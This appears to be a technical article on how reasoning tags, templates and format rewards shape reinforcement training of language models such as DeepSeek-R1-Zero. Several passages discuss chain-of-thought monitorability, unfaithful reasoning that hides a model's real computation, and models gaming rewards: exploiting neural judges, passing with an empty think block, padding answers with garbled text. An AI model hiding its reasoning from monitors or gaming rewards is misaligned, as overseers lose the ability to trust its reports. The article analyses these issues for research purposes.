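# Output-format templates and the visibility of reasoning in reinforcement-trained language models

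## What reasoning tags are and how verifiable rewards train them

Reasoning tags are a pair of markers that separate a language model's working from its final answer. The model writes an opening tag, its intermediate steps, a closing tag, and then the answer. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer, and they put each problem in a fixed template that specifies this layout. The format became common after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained this way.

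The text between the tags has since drawn interest as evidence of what a model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. How much a reader can learn from the text depends on how the model came to write it.

### One token at a time

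A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for a family of models from Alibaba, puts an English token at three to four characters and the Qwen vocabulary at 151,646 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each vocabulary entry as the next token, and the software picks one. That token joins the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the state before step t as the question q followed by all the output so far:

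s_t = (q, o_1, …, o_{t−1})

At each step of generation, the model processes its own earlier words as input in the same way as the question, so they can serve as working memory. Generation ends when the model produces an end token or reaches its length limit.

Almost all leading models are transformers, networks that pass the sequence through a fixed stack of layers. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, information moves only upwards through the stack within a single run, so an intermediate result can go through at most as many successive steps as there are layers. A longer question lets more positions work in parallel but doesn't add successive steps. A written token gets around this limit because it re-enters at the bottom of the stack, where all the layers can process it again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024)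 states that without intermediate steps, the network's depth bounds the number of serial computations, and that T written steps raise the bound to T.

He and colleagues tested this on a task where the input is a list of rearrangements of a few objects and the answer is the single rearrangement that results from applying them all in order. A model that writes down the running result after each item has to do only one small step at a time. Small transformers trained to do this reached perfect accuracy on lists of 8 to 128 items, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps before the answer. Models without written steps could solve only lists short enough for their number of layers. Erasing the steps also lowered open reasoning models' accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) likens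 written intermediate values to variables that a program stores and reads back, though its evidence comes from two synthetic tasks and one small model.

The argument applies only to problems with enough steps that depend on one another. A model may also write out steps it doesn't need, so Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of reasoning in text from the propensity to do it.

### Base models, templates and tags

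In the simplest recipe, training starts from a base model, which has been trained only to continue text, not yet to answer questions or follow instructions. Given a bare question, a base model may well continue it with more of the question. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or extended it. When the questions had no surrounding text, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, answered least often.

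A template is the fixed text around a question that specifies how the model should lay out its response. Models trained further after pretraining learn a particular chat template, in which control tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model has not learned those tokens, so DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero was a few sentences of plain English that introduce a conversation and ask for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags.

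A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, whether or not tags surround it. In 2022, two groups improved performance on complex tasks by prompting models to write such reasoning, without changing the models themselves. Wei's group included worked examples in the prompt, and Kojima's group added the words "Let's think step by step".

The think block is the part of a response between the opening and closing think tags, and tagged reasoning is the text the model writes there. Some models, such as Qwen3, have two modes. In THINK mode, the model fills the block itself. In NO-THINK mode, the template supplies an empty, closed block, and the model starts its answer right after it.

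A reasoning tag is a single token if developers have added it to the model's vocabulary. Otherwise, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits it like any other string, and the model has to generate it piece by piece. Mistral AI switched from text tags to dedicated tokens within its Magistral models. Version 2506 wrote the tags as strings in the same stream as the answer, while versions 2507 and 2509 use control tokens and return the reasoning as a separate chunk. According to the company's model card, *Magistral Small 2509*, the change makes the reasoning easier for software to extract and avoids confusion when a prompt happens to contain the tag as text. Qwen also uses dedicated tokens for Qwen3, and a comment in vLLM's *deepseek v32*, code for running DeepSeek-V3.2, identifies the closing think tag as an added token.

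A tag can be a single entry in a tokenizer's vocabulary without being flagged as a special token. A tokenizer listing in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* shows the two think tags as single entries, numbers 151667 and 151668, but marks both "false" in the column that flags special tokens. Someone setting up training should check the vocabulary itself, because the flag alone doesn't show whether a tag is one entry.

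### One training step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer, and training makes responses that pass more likely. The checker needs a reliable way to find the answer, such as a required box around it. For programming problems, the checker runs the code against test cases.

A training step begins with a question from the training set. The current model writes several responses, which differ because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The checker gives each response a reward. An algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each response scored above or below its group's average. An update to the model's weights then makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable.

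The algorithm that DeepSeek used is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the model writes four responses, and correctness is the only reward. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

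| Response | Steps written | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; total 408 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; total 398 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 78; total 418 | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | none | 384 | 0 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues explain that every token of a response receives the same advantage. Because the checker looks only at the final number, training makes the two correct products in response B less likely along with the faulty sum. It raises the same products in response A by three times as much, and over many samples the steps that tend to precede right answers become more likely. Response D also becomes less likely, but has no such increase to offset the drop. A reward for correctness alone can therefore make written working more common, even though the working itself earns no reward. The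 working doesn't have to be sound, since response A would still have had an advantage of +1.73 if it had reached 408 through nonsense.

If a share p of the group is correct, each right response gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single correct response out of sixteen therefore gets +3.87, while fifteen correct responses out of sixteen get only +0.26 each. If all responses are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, includes the share of such uniform groups in its list of logged metrics. The starting model matters so much because the algorithm can't learn from a question that the model never answers correctly. Liu and colleagues checked their base models for this problem by counting how often at least one of eight attempts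 succeeded.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice before GRPO, doesn't need a group of responses. Instead, it trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. DeepSeek's supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains that this prediction is hard for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward, which requires generating several responses per question.

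GRPO uses two restraints to keep a single update from changing the model too much. It clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's output, so that moving the ratio beyond a set range does not improve the training objective any further. The original version also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Hugging Face turns that penalty off by default, citing several studies that found it was not essential.

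### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this procedure directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of fine-tuning the base model on human-written example answers before reinforcement learning, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

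The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the format reward on whether the response put its reasoning inside the required tags. Both came from fixed rules, and neither assessed the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because it had observed that large-scale training leads models to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

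Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. During training, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew much longer. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the final accuracy to 86.7%.

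DeepSeek's claim that reasoning emerged from reinforcement learning alone is accurate for the training stage, but the base model had already seen reasoning in pretraining. According to the supplement, the pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, with many traces of reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues also found self-correction phrases such as "wait" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning, so the rewards could select from habits the model already had.

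DeepSeek trained a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base as R1-Zero. It added further stages, including fine-tuning on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. R1-Zero's recipe was simpler, and by March 2025 Liu and colleagues had cited several attempts to reproduce it.

### Four senses of visible reasoning

People who call a model's reasoning visible may mean that the model generates it as text or that someone gets to see that text. They may also mean that the text is legible (a person or another model can read it as ordinary reasoning) or faithful (it reflects the computation that produced the answer).

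Suppose a tutoring company asks a model to compute 17 × 24 and accidentally leaves the answer key in the prompt. The model copies 408 from the key but writes out a multiplication in its think block. The company's app discards the block and sends the student only the number, so the reasoning exists as generated text that the student never sees. An engineer can easily read it in the logs. But the reasoning is not faithful, because the model would have answered 418 if the key had been misprinted as 418.

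*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that, on certain problems whose parts a model can work on in parallel, transformers did better when they generated a row of dots in place of reasoning than when they answered immediately. The dots gave the model room for extra computation but contained no readable reasoning. The finding is compatible with that of He and colleagues, because dots add width and their result concerns problems that need depth. On those problems the model has to use the content of the chain to reach the answer, but their theorems do not require that content to be readable or faithful. A model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this unlikely by default, since pretraining on human text creates a strong tendency to use language as people do, but R1-Zero already mixed English and Chinese within single responses.

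Developers decide separately whether to show the reasoning to users. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on this. Users who see the reasoning can report problems, but showing it also gives developers a motive to train it to look safe, and that training could make it less informative.

Oversight depends most directly on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect what the model does. Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful, because an incomplete account may still include the sentence that reveals a plan. A think block that looks innocent is weaker evidence than one that reveals a plan, especially on tasks the model could have done without writing anything, because any harmful reasoning may never have appeared in the text.

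## Writing the template and the format reward

To get a model to write a think block, developers put a template around the question and write code that scores the layout of the response. Small choices in either can change which responses training makes more likely, and some of them favor a wrong answer over a right one.

### The R1 template, clause by clause

*DeepSeek-R1* prints the full template for R1-Zero, which opens with "A conversation between User and Assistant." This sentence makes the base model's prompt look like a transcript, where a reply normally follows a question. The next sentence, "The user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it", makes the likely reply a solution rather than another question.

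The template then specifies that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and gives the user the answer afterwards. This order matters because reasoning written after the answer could not affect it. The phrase "in the mind" is figurative, since the model writes its reasoning as text in the same response.

The template then specifies the tags twice. It first describes one pair for the reasoning and another for the answer, then writes out the whole layout with the placeholders "reasoning process here" and "answer here" between the tags. This layout gives the model literal strings to copy in the right order. The template ends with the label "User:", the question, and the label "Assistant:", after which the model begins its response.

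The template has no instructions for the model to check its work, try another method or keep to one language. DeepSeek left these out to see how the reasoning would develop without them. The template also doesn't tell the model to put its final answer in a box, so that instruction has to come with the question.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source version of the R1-Zero recipe for Qwen2.5 base models, keeps DeepSeek's wording and adds the missing instruction. Before each question, the template instructs the model to put its answer inside answer tags and states that software will extract it from a box. The template also ends differently, with an opening think tag after the label "Assistant:".

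With that ending, the first token the model writes is already inside the think block, so the model can't leave out the opening tag or start with the answer outside the block. It still has to write the closing tag, and it can do so immediately. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained with both kinds of ending and wrote that supplying the tag gives stronger guidance and speeds up convergence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also ended their prompt with an opening think tag in *Guided-RLVR*.

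When the template supplies the opening tag, the tag is part of the prompt, so reward code that receives only the model's response will not find it.

### Coding the format check

A format check can match the whole response against a pattern or count tags. In the Python code here, the names in capitals stand for the tag strings, and the prompt already includes the opening think tag.

```python
def format_by_pattern(response):
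    text = THINK_OPEN + response
    layout = (THINK_OPEN + r".*?" + THINK_CLOSE + r"\s*"
              + ANSWER_OPEN + r".*?" + ANSWER_CLOSE + r"\s*")
    return 1.0 if re.fullmatch(layout, text, re.DOTALL) else 0.0

def format_by_count(response):
    tags = [THINK_CLOSE, ANSWER_OPEN, ANSWER_CLOSE]
    return sum(response.count(tag) == 1 for tag in tags) / len(tags)
```

The function adds the missing tag back before matching the response against the pattern. The symbols `.*?` match any run of characters, including none, and the DOTALL setting lets that run include line breaks. The function returns 1 if the response consists of a think block followed by an answer block, with only white space allowed before, between or after them, and 0 otherwise.

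The counting function follows the scheme of Lu and colleagues. Each required tag earns an equal share of the reward only if it appears exactly once. The share is a quarter when the model writes all four tags and a third when the prompt supplies the first. The function does not check the order of the tags, because Lu and colleagues found that their models learned the right order without a reward for it.

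Partial credit helps most at the start of training. Suppose none of the responses to a question has the complete layout, but one has a closing think tag. The pattern check gives all of them 0, so the format reward has no effect on that update. The tag count gives that response a third of a point, so training makes its tokens more likely.

### Extracting the answer

The accuracy reward needs its own code to find the answer. Lu et al. search the whole response for a boxed answer and compare it with the reference answer, using libraries that handle mathematical expressions. Hu et al. and Yang et al. extract only the text between the answer tags. A correct boxed answer without tags therefore earns the accuracy reward under the first method but not under the second.

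The comparison can also go wrong after the code has found the answer. For 17 × 24, a plain string comparison rejects "408.0" when the reference is "408". Yang and colleagues ignore capitalization and, where possible, convert both answers to decimal numbers and allow a small tolerance. That conversion handles "408.0" but fails on a fraction such as "1/2", so many developers use a mathematics library.

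Some questions have several correct answers. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles that require assigning 0 or 1 to each variable so that a set of conditions holds. Their code extracts the string of zeros and ones and uses a solver to check it against the conditions, so any valid assignment counts. Hu and colleagues instead removed question types that their rule could not check well, including proofs and multiple-choice questions.

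Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied the R1-Zero approach to a model with a trillion parameters and at first graded its responses with fixed rules. For harder problems, whose answers can take many forms, they replaced the rules with another language model that compares each response with the reference answer. This grader can handle more kinds of answers, but it reintroduces the risk, which DeepSeek had avoided, that the model being trained will learn to exploit it.

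### Four responses to one question

What the model learns depends on how the two rewards are combined. Suppose the model writes four responses to 17 × 24. Two give the correct answer, 408, and two give 398. One response in each pair has the required tags. With DeepSeek's equal weights, accuracy and format are worth one point each. The table shows each response's total reward and GRPO advantage under the two ways of extracting the answer.

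| Response | Reward, answer read anywhere | Advantage | Reward, answer read only inside tags | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, tagged | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
| 408, untagged | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 398, tagged | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| 398, untagged | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

If the checker reads the answer anywhere in the response, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Because format and correctness have equal weights, the correct untagged response and the wrong tagged response both receive the mean reward, so neither affects the update.

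If the checker reads answers only inside the tags, the correct untagged response loses the accuracy point as well as the format point. The mean falls to 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. Training now makes the wrong tagged response, including its faulty sum, more likely. It makes the correct untagged response less likely, by as much as the response that has neither the right answer nor the tags.

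A lower weight for the format reward changes this. Let w be the number of points for correct tags, with one point for a correct answer. When the checker reads answers anywhere, the advantages of the four responses, in the order of the table, are

(1 + w)/√(1 + w²), (1 − w)/√(1 + w²), −(1 − w)/√(1 + w²), −(1 + w)/√(1 + w²)

Zhao and colleagues used two format rewards worth 0.05 each, so a response that satisfies both gets w = 0.1. The advantages are then +1.09 and +0.90 for the correct responses with and without tags, and −0.90 and −1.09 for the wrong ones. If the checker reads only inside the tags, the correct untagged response gets no reward, and the group's mean reward falls to (1 + 2w)/4. The wrong tagged response then has a positive advantage only if w is more than 0.5. At w = 0.1, its advantage is −0.43.

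However, a low weight doesn't limit the format reward's influence when all the answers in a group are wrong, as on questions the model cannot yet solve. If one of four wrong responses has the tags, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the tagged response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer among four. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but it makes little difference at this scale.

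### When every response has the tags

Once all responses in a group comply, the format reward adds the same amount to each of them. The mean rises by that amount and the standard deviation stays the same:

(r_i + w) − mean(r_1 + w, …, r_G + w) = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

When every response in a group receives the same format reward, the advantages are exactly what they would be without one. Lu and colleagues use this property for templates that impose no format by giving every response a reward of 1. The reward also cancels when no response complies, so it affects only groups in which some responses follow the layout and others don't.

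Groups in which only the format reward varies can still occur late in training. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in all sixteen responses but omits a tag in one. The accuracy rewards are equal, so the format reward alone sets the advantages, which are −3.87 for the untagged response and +0.26 for each of the others. The penalty is just as large when the format weight is 0.05. This preserves the format, but it also lets a bug in the format check drive updates on questions the model already answers correctly.

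### An empty block can earn full reward

Neither function in the code above checks the contents of the think block. If the model closes the block immediately and writes 408 between answer tags, it earns the full format and accuracy rewards. It can also earn both by leaving the block empty and putting all its working inside the answer tags, as long as the checker looks for a boxed answer there.

The format reward depends only on the tags, so only the accuracy reward can favor written steps. If the model can answer a question without steps, it earns the same score whether the reasoning block is empty or full. A developer could require a minimum number of words in the block, but the model could satisfy that rule with filler.

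A high format score during training shows that software can separate the two parts of a response, but the first part may still be illegible or misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### Training without a format reward

Hu and colleagues dropped the format reward. A response earned 1 if the text between its answer tags matched the reference and 0 otherwise. In the four-response example, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO would give advantages of +1.73 to the correct tagged response and −0.58 to each of the others. Hu and colleagues used PPO, so their values differed, but their scheme also gave a wrong response no credit for having tags.

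Hu and colleagues' models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, still learned the layout early in training. The reward did require the format, because a correct answer outside the tags earned 0. The prompt also helped by supplying the opening think tag, and the base models already produced well-formatted responses with high probability before training. A base model that never wrote answer tags would earn 0 on every response and have nothing to learn from. Hu and colleagues also argued that a simpler reward gives a model fewer ways to earn points without solving the problem.

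Lu and colleagues got the opposite result when they removed the format reward. Their method mixes many templates in one training run. Some specify DeepSeek's tags, some specify free-form working, some begin the reply with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and some include a separate block in which the model checks its solution. For each question, the software picks a template at random and uses it for the whole group, so GRPO compares only responses written under the same instructions. Each template has its own format reward.

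Without those rewards, a model with 1.5 billion parameters mostly ignored the templates and wrote free-form reasoning. Its accuracy stayed below that of the run with format rewards and collapsed after about 1,500 steps.

The two results are consistent once we account for how each study checked answers. Lu and colleagues read the answer from a box, which a model can write without any tags, so tags earned nothing once they removed the format reward. In the experiment of Hu and colleagues, a model could earn the accuracy reward only by using the tags. This difference in checkers predicts the direction of both results, but it may not explain the whole difference between them, because the studies also differ in model size, algorithm and number of templates.

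Mixing templates seems to have made training more stable. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the comparison runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while the mixed run kept improving for more than 2,000. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The mixed method averaged 45.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 42.6% for GRPO and 44.1% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Lu and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks, one of which has only 30 questions, so a one-point lead over DAPO is weak evidence.

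### Text after the answer

A checker that has found the right answer may ignore any text after it. Tang and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two formats on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. The loose format required a think block followed by the answer. The strict format also required answer tags, with the end-of-response token immediately after the closing answer tag.

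Under the loose format, responses quickly got longer while the reward stayed flat. When Tang and colleagues read the responses, they found that the model gave its answer and then wrote garbled text without stopping. Responses ended properly under the strict format, which Tang and colleagues used for all later training.

Such text can survive because GRPO reinforces all the tokens of a correct response alike, including any nonsense after the answer. The way the training loss weights long responses can add to the growth. Tang and colleagues introduced the answer tags and the stopping rule together, so their comparison doesn't show which one solved the problem. They credit the stopping rule, which is plausible given that the garbled text came after the answer. Yang and colleagues guard against the same fault by penalizing text after the final tag and telling the model in the prompt to end its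 response there.

Lu and colleagues tried another rule to stop the model from adding gibberish. It set the reward to 0 if 70 or more characters followed the final box. Training collapsed early and performance dropped substantially. They concluded that simple sums of points for tags often work best and that complicated conditions can reduce accuracy.

The two findings don't settle how strict a format should be. Tang and colleagues worked with a model about seventy times as large, and their rule required one particular ending, whereas the character limit could also penalize a harmless closing sentence. The strict-format runs of the SimpleRL-Zoo project provide evidence on the same question for a range of base models. A developer who adds a strict rule should at least check how many correct responses from the starting model would fail it.

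### When the reward never sees the reasoning

A format reward can also fail because other software changes the response before the check runs. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, had this problem with DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models fine-tuned on R1's output. Other Qwen and Llama models satisfied Open-R1's format reward almost immediately, but the distilled ones did not seem to. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, project member lewtun traced the problem to the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into a single string.

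The training code wrapped responses in DeepSeek's chat template, which made it impossible for the model to pass the format check. The template puts the opening think tag in the prompt, so the response does not contain it. The template also keeps only the part of a reply that comes after the closing think tag. In a test with the question 1 + 1, the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning, a closing think tag and a solution with 2 in a box. When lewtun passed the finished conversation through the template again, the reasoning disappeared.

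Another participant in the thread pointed out that the missing opening tag alone was enough to break the check. The reward function received only the response, but its pattern began with the opening tag, which was in the prompt. The function also required answer tags, which the distilled models don't write unless prompted to.

Participants suggested having the reward function add the opening tag before it checks the format, as in the code above, or replacing the chat template with one that keeps the reasoning. The project eventually let users supply their own template. lewtun thought the format reward was probably unnecessary for the distilled models, since they already write their reasoning in a think block.

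A fault like this is easy to miss. If the format reward is 0 for every response, it cancels out of the advantages, and accuracy can still rise. If the accuracy checker also needs the missing tags, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing.

The format reward can also stay flat when the reward code works. Another participant trained a small instruction-tuned model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, with a warm-up that raised the learning rate gradually from a low value, and the model learned both rewards. In a run without the warm-up, the model learned the accuracy reward faster, but its format reward stayed at 0. This is one person's report of a few runs, but it shows why a developer should test the reward code separately from training.

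### Checks before training

The quickest check is to print the exact string that the reward function receives, next to the full prompt, for a few real responses. This would have exposed the Open-R1 fault at once. It also shows whether the software removes special tokens when it converts token IDs back into text. If the think tags are among those tokens, the format reward will never find them. The end token often disappears in the same way, so a rule that requires a proper stop may have to check the token IDs instead of the text.

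The next check is to score a few hand-written responses whose correct scores the developer already knows. The table below scores responses to 17 × 24 under two reward designs. One counts tags and reads the last box in the response, while the other matches the full pattern and reads the box inside the first answer block. The prompt supplies the opening think tag. Each cell gives the format reward followed by the accuracy reward.

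| Hand-written response | Tag count, last box | Full pattern, first answer block |
|---|---|---|
| Working, closing think tag, answer block with 408 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 408 in a box, no tags | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |
| Closing think tag at once, answer block with 408 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Correct layout with 408, then a page of repeated text | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Working, closing think tag, answer block with 398, another with 408 | 1/3 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
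| Working that breaks off at the length limit | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

The response with two answer blocks reveals a weakness in both designs. The full pattern accepts it because `.*?` can run past one closing answer tag to reach a later one. The tag count removes most of the format reward, but the accuracy checker still accepts the last guess. A developer can fix both problems by requiring each tag exactly once before giving any credit for accuracy. The empty block passes all of these checks, so excluding it requires a separate rule.

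The developer should then sample several responses per question from the untrained model and sort them by whether they are correct and whether they have tags, as in the four-response example. If many correct answers lack tags and the checker reads only inside them, early training will lower the probability of correct answers. If wrong tagged responses have positive advantages on average, the format weight is too high or the extraction is too narrow. If almost no responses have tags, the full pattern will rarely give any reward, so it is better to start with partial credit or a supplied opening tag. The same sample shows how often the model keeps writing after its answer and how many correct responses a stopping rule would reject.

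During a short trial run, the developer should log the format and accuracy rewards separately, because their sum can hide a failure. A model that formats every tag correctly but gets every answer wrong can have the same average reward as one that gets every answer right but uses no tags.

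## Fitting the template to the base model

A template can be wrong for a model even when the reward code has no bugs. Base models are pretrained on different text, so a template that makes one model likely to produce a solution can keep another from answering, even if that other model can do the mathematics.

### The same model under different prompts

Liu and colleagues compared three prompts on six base models: the R1 template, which ends with an opening think tag; Qwen's chat format, whose system message contains instructions to reason step by step and box the answer; and the question with no template.

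Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with the bare question. The Qwen2.5 models did best with the bare question, which they answered every time. Liu and colleagues then measured the accuracy of two Qwen mathematics models on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They also tested the traditional prompt for base models, which puts four worked examples before the question.

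| Prompt | 1.5B model, MATH500 | 1.5B model, average of five | 7B model, MATH500 | 7B model, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The weights are the same in every row, so the 7B model's zero can't reflect a lack of mathematical knowledge. The model may have written something other than a solution, reached the 3,000-token limit, or put its answer somewhere the grader didn't check. The last explanation is plausible because the R1 template doesn't mention putting the answer in a box, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

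Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the pretraining data. Qwen's developers pretrained Qwen2.5-Math partly on question-answer pairs from a chat model. If each pair appeared as plain text, with the answer directly after the question, then a bare question matches that data more closely than a question in any template. DeepSeek-V3-Base seems to have been trained on much less text of this kind, so it needs the R1 template's opening description of a conversation to make an answer likely. This explanation remains a hypothesis about the Qwen data, but it fits the results for both models.

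*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply lowered the accuracy of the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not learned that template.

Comparing too few prompts can also leave out the best one. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot, tried only the R1 and Qwen templates and kept the better one for each model. It used the Qwen template for the Qwen2.5 models and the R1 template for DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the later comparison, the Qwen models did better still with no template.

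In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models and chose prompts by how well each model followed instructions. The stronger models got a chat format with a request for a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models got only the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and the phrase "Let's think step by step". With the more complex prompt, weak models had written a lot of irrelevant text early in training, which made training unstable.

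### Training can repair a bad start

Liu and colleagues next trained the 1.5B model with each of the three prompts on each of four question sets: 57,000 varied problems, 12,000 competition problems from MATH, 8,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 2,000 basic arithmetic and algebra problems. They used a version of GRPO that they had corrected for a bias in how it weights responses.

After training on a suitable question set, all three prompts averaged about 40% on the five benchmarks. Their starting scores ranged from 7.9% to 33.1%, so training removed nearly all of the difference between them.

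The choice of questions mattered most for the R1 template, where performance levelled off lower when the question set was narrow. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K gave the best final result, even though its problems are much easier than most of the test problems. Liu and colleagues infer that when the template suits the model, training mostly reinforces correct reasoning that the model already produces, and simple questions are enough for that. When the template is a bad match, the model has more to learn from training and needs a broader set of questions.

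A suitable template does not make up for a lack of relevant pretraining. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning with the R1 template, the model improved only slightly. The same procedure produced much larger gains when they first continued the model's pretraining on mathematical text.

### Measuring how much of a gain is recovery

A developer who started the 1.5B model with the R1 template could report a gain of 32 points. Most of that gain would only bring the model back to the accuracy it already had without a template. Let B_t be the base model's accuracy with template t, B* its accuracy with the best template tried, and R_t the trained model's accuracy with template t. The gain then splits into two parts:

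R_t − B_t = (B* − B_t) + (R_t − B*)

The first part is the recovery of performance lost to the template, and the second is improvement beyond what the base model could do with a better prompt. The next table applies this split to the runs of Liu and colleagues, with 40% as the final score and 33.1% as the best starting score.

| Prompt | Before training | Total gain | Recovery | Beyond the best prompt |
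|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| No template | 33.1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Recovering ability the base model already had accounts for about 78% of the gain with the R1 template and 56% with the Qwen template. These percentages only divide up the total gain, and they don't show that training first restores the old ability and then adds a new one. A claim that training improved reasoning should be based on a comparison with the base model's score in the prompt format that suits it best.

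Comparisons across papers need the same care. Zeng and colleagues report that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 63.6% to 80.2% on MATH500, a gain of 16.6 points. That final score would be a gain of 80 points over the score Liu and colleagues report for the same base model with the R1 template, 30 points over their score with the Qwen template, and 11 points over their score with no template. The two groups used different evaluation settings, so these cross-paper gains are approximate.

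To measure the split, a developer should score the base model before training with at least the bare question, a plain question-and-answer layout, the model's chat template, a few worked examples and the intended training template. Every test should use the same questions, length limit and sampling settings. To find out why a template scores badly, it helps to log the share of responses that attempt an answer, the share in which the grader finds one, and the share that reach the length limit.

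The developer should choose the best template on one set of questions and measure B* on another, because picking the highest of several noisy scores on the test set would make the baseline too high. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points with 500 questions and about 9 points with the 30 questions of one year's AIME, so small differences between templates are weak evidence that one is better. The developer should also test the trained model with several templates, since a gain that appears only with the training template may be of little use elsewhere.

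### The answer extractor can create a gain

Even with a fixed template, the program that extracts the answers can favor the trained model. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect on released models by scoring the same stored responses twice. The first scoring used answer extractors from public code, most of which look for a box first. The second used a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

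On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, training raised the measured accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxes. For the same responses, the gain was 9.8 points with a second extractor and only 1.0 point with a third, which also looked for letters in the text. The base model had often written its choice in a sentence, while the trained model put the same choice in a box.

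Lyu pooled the results for four pairs of base and trained 7B models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the common extractor, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The share was 77% when language models read the responses independently. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt reduced the share only to 79%, because the trained models still boxed their answers more often than the base models.

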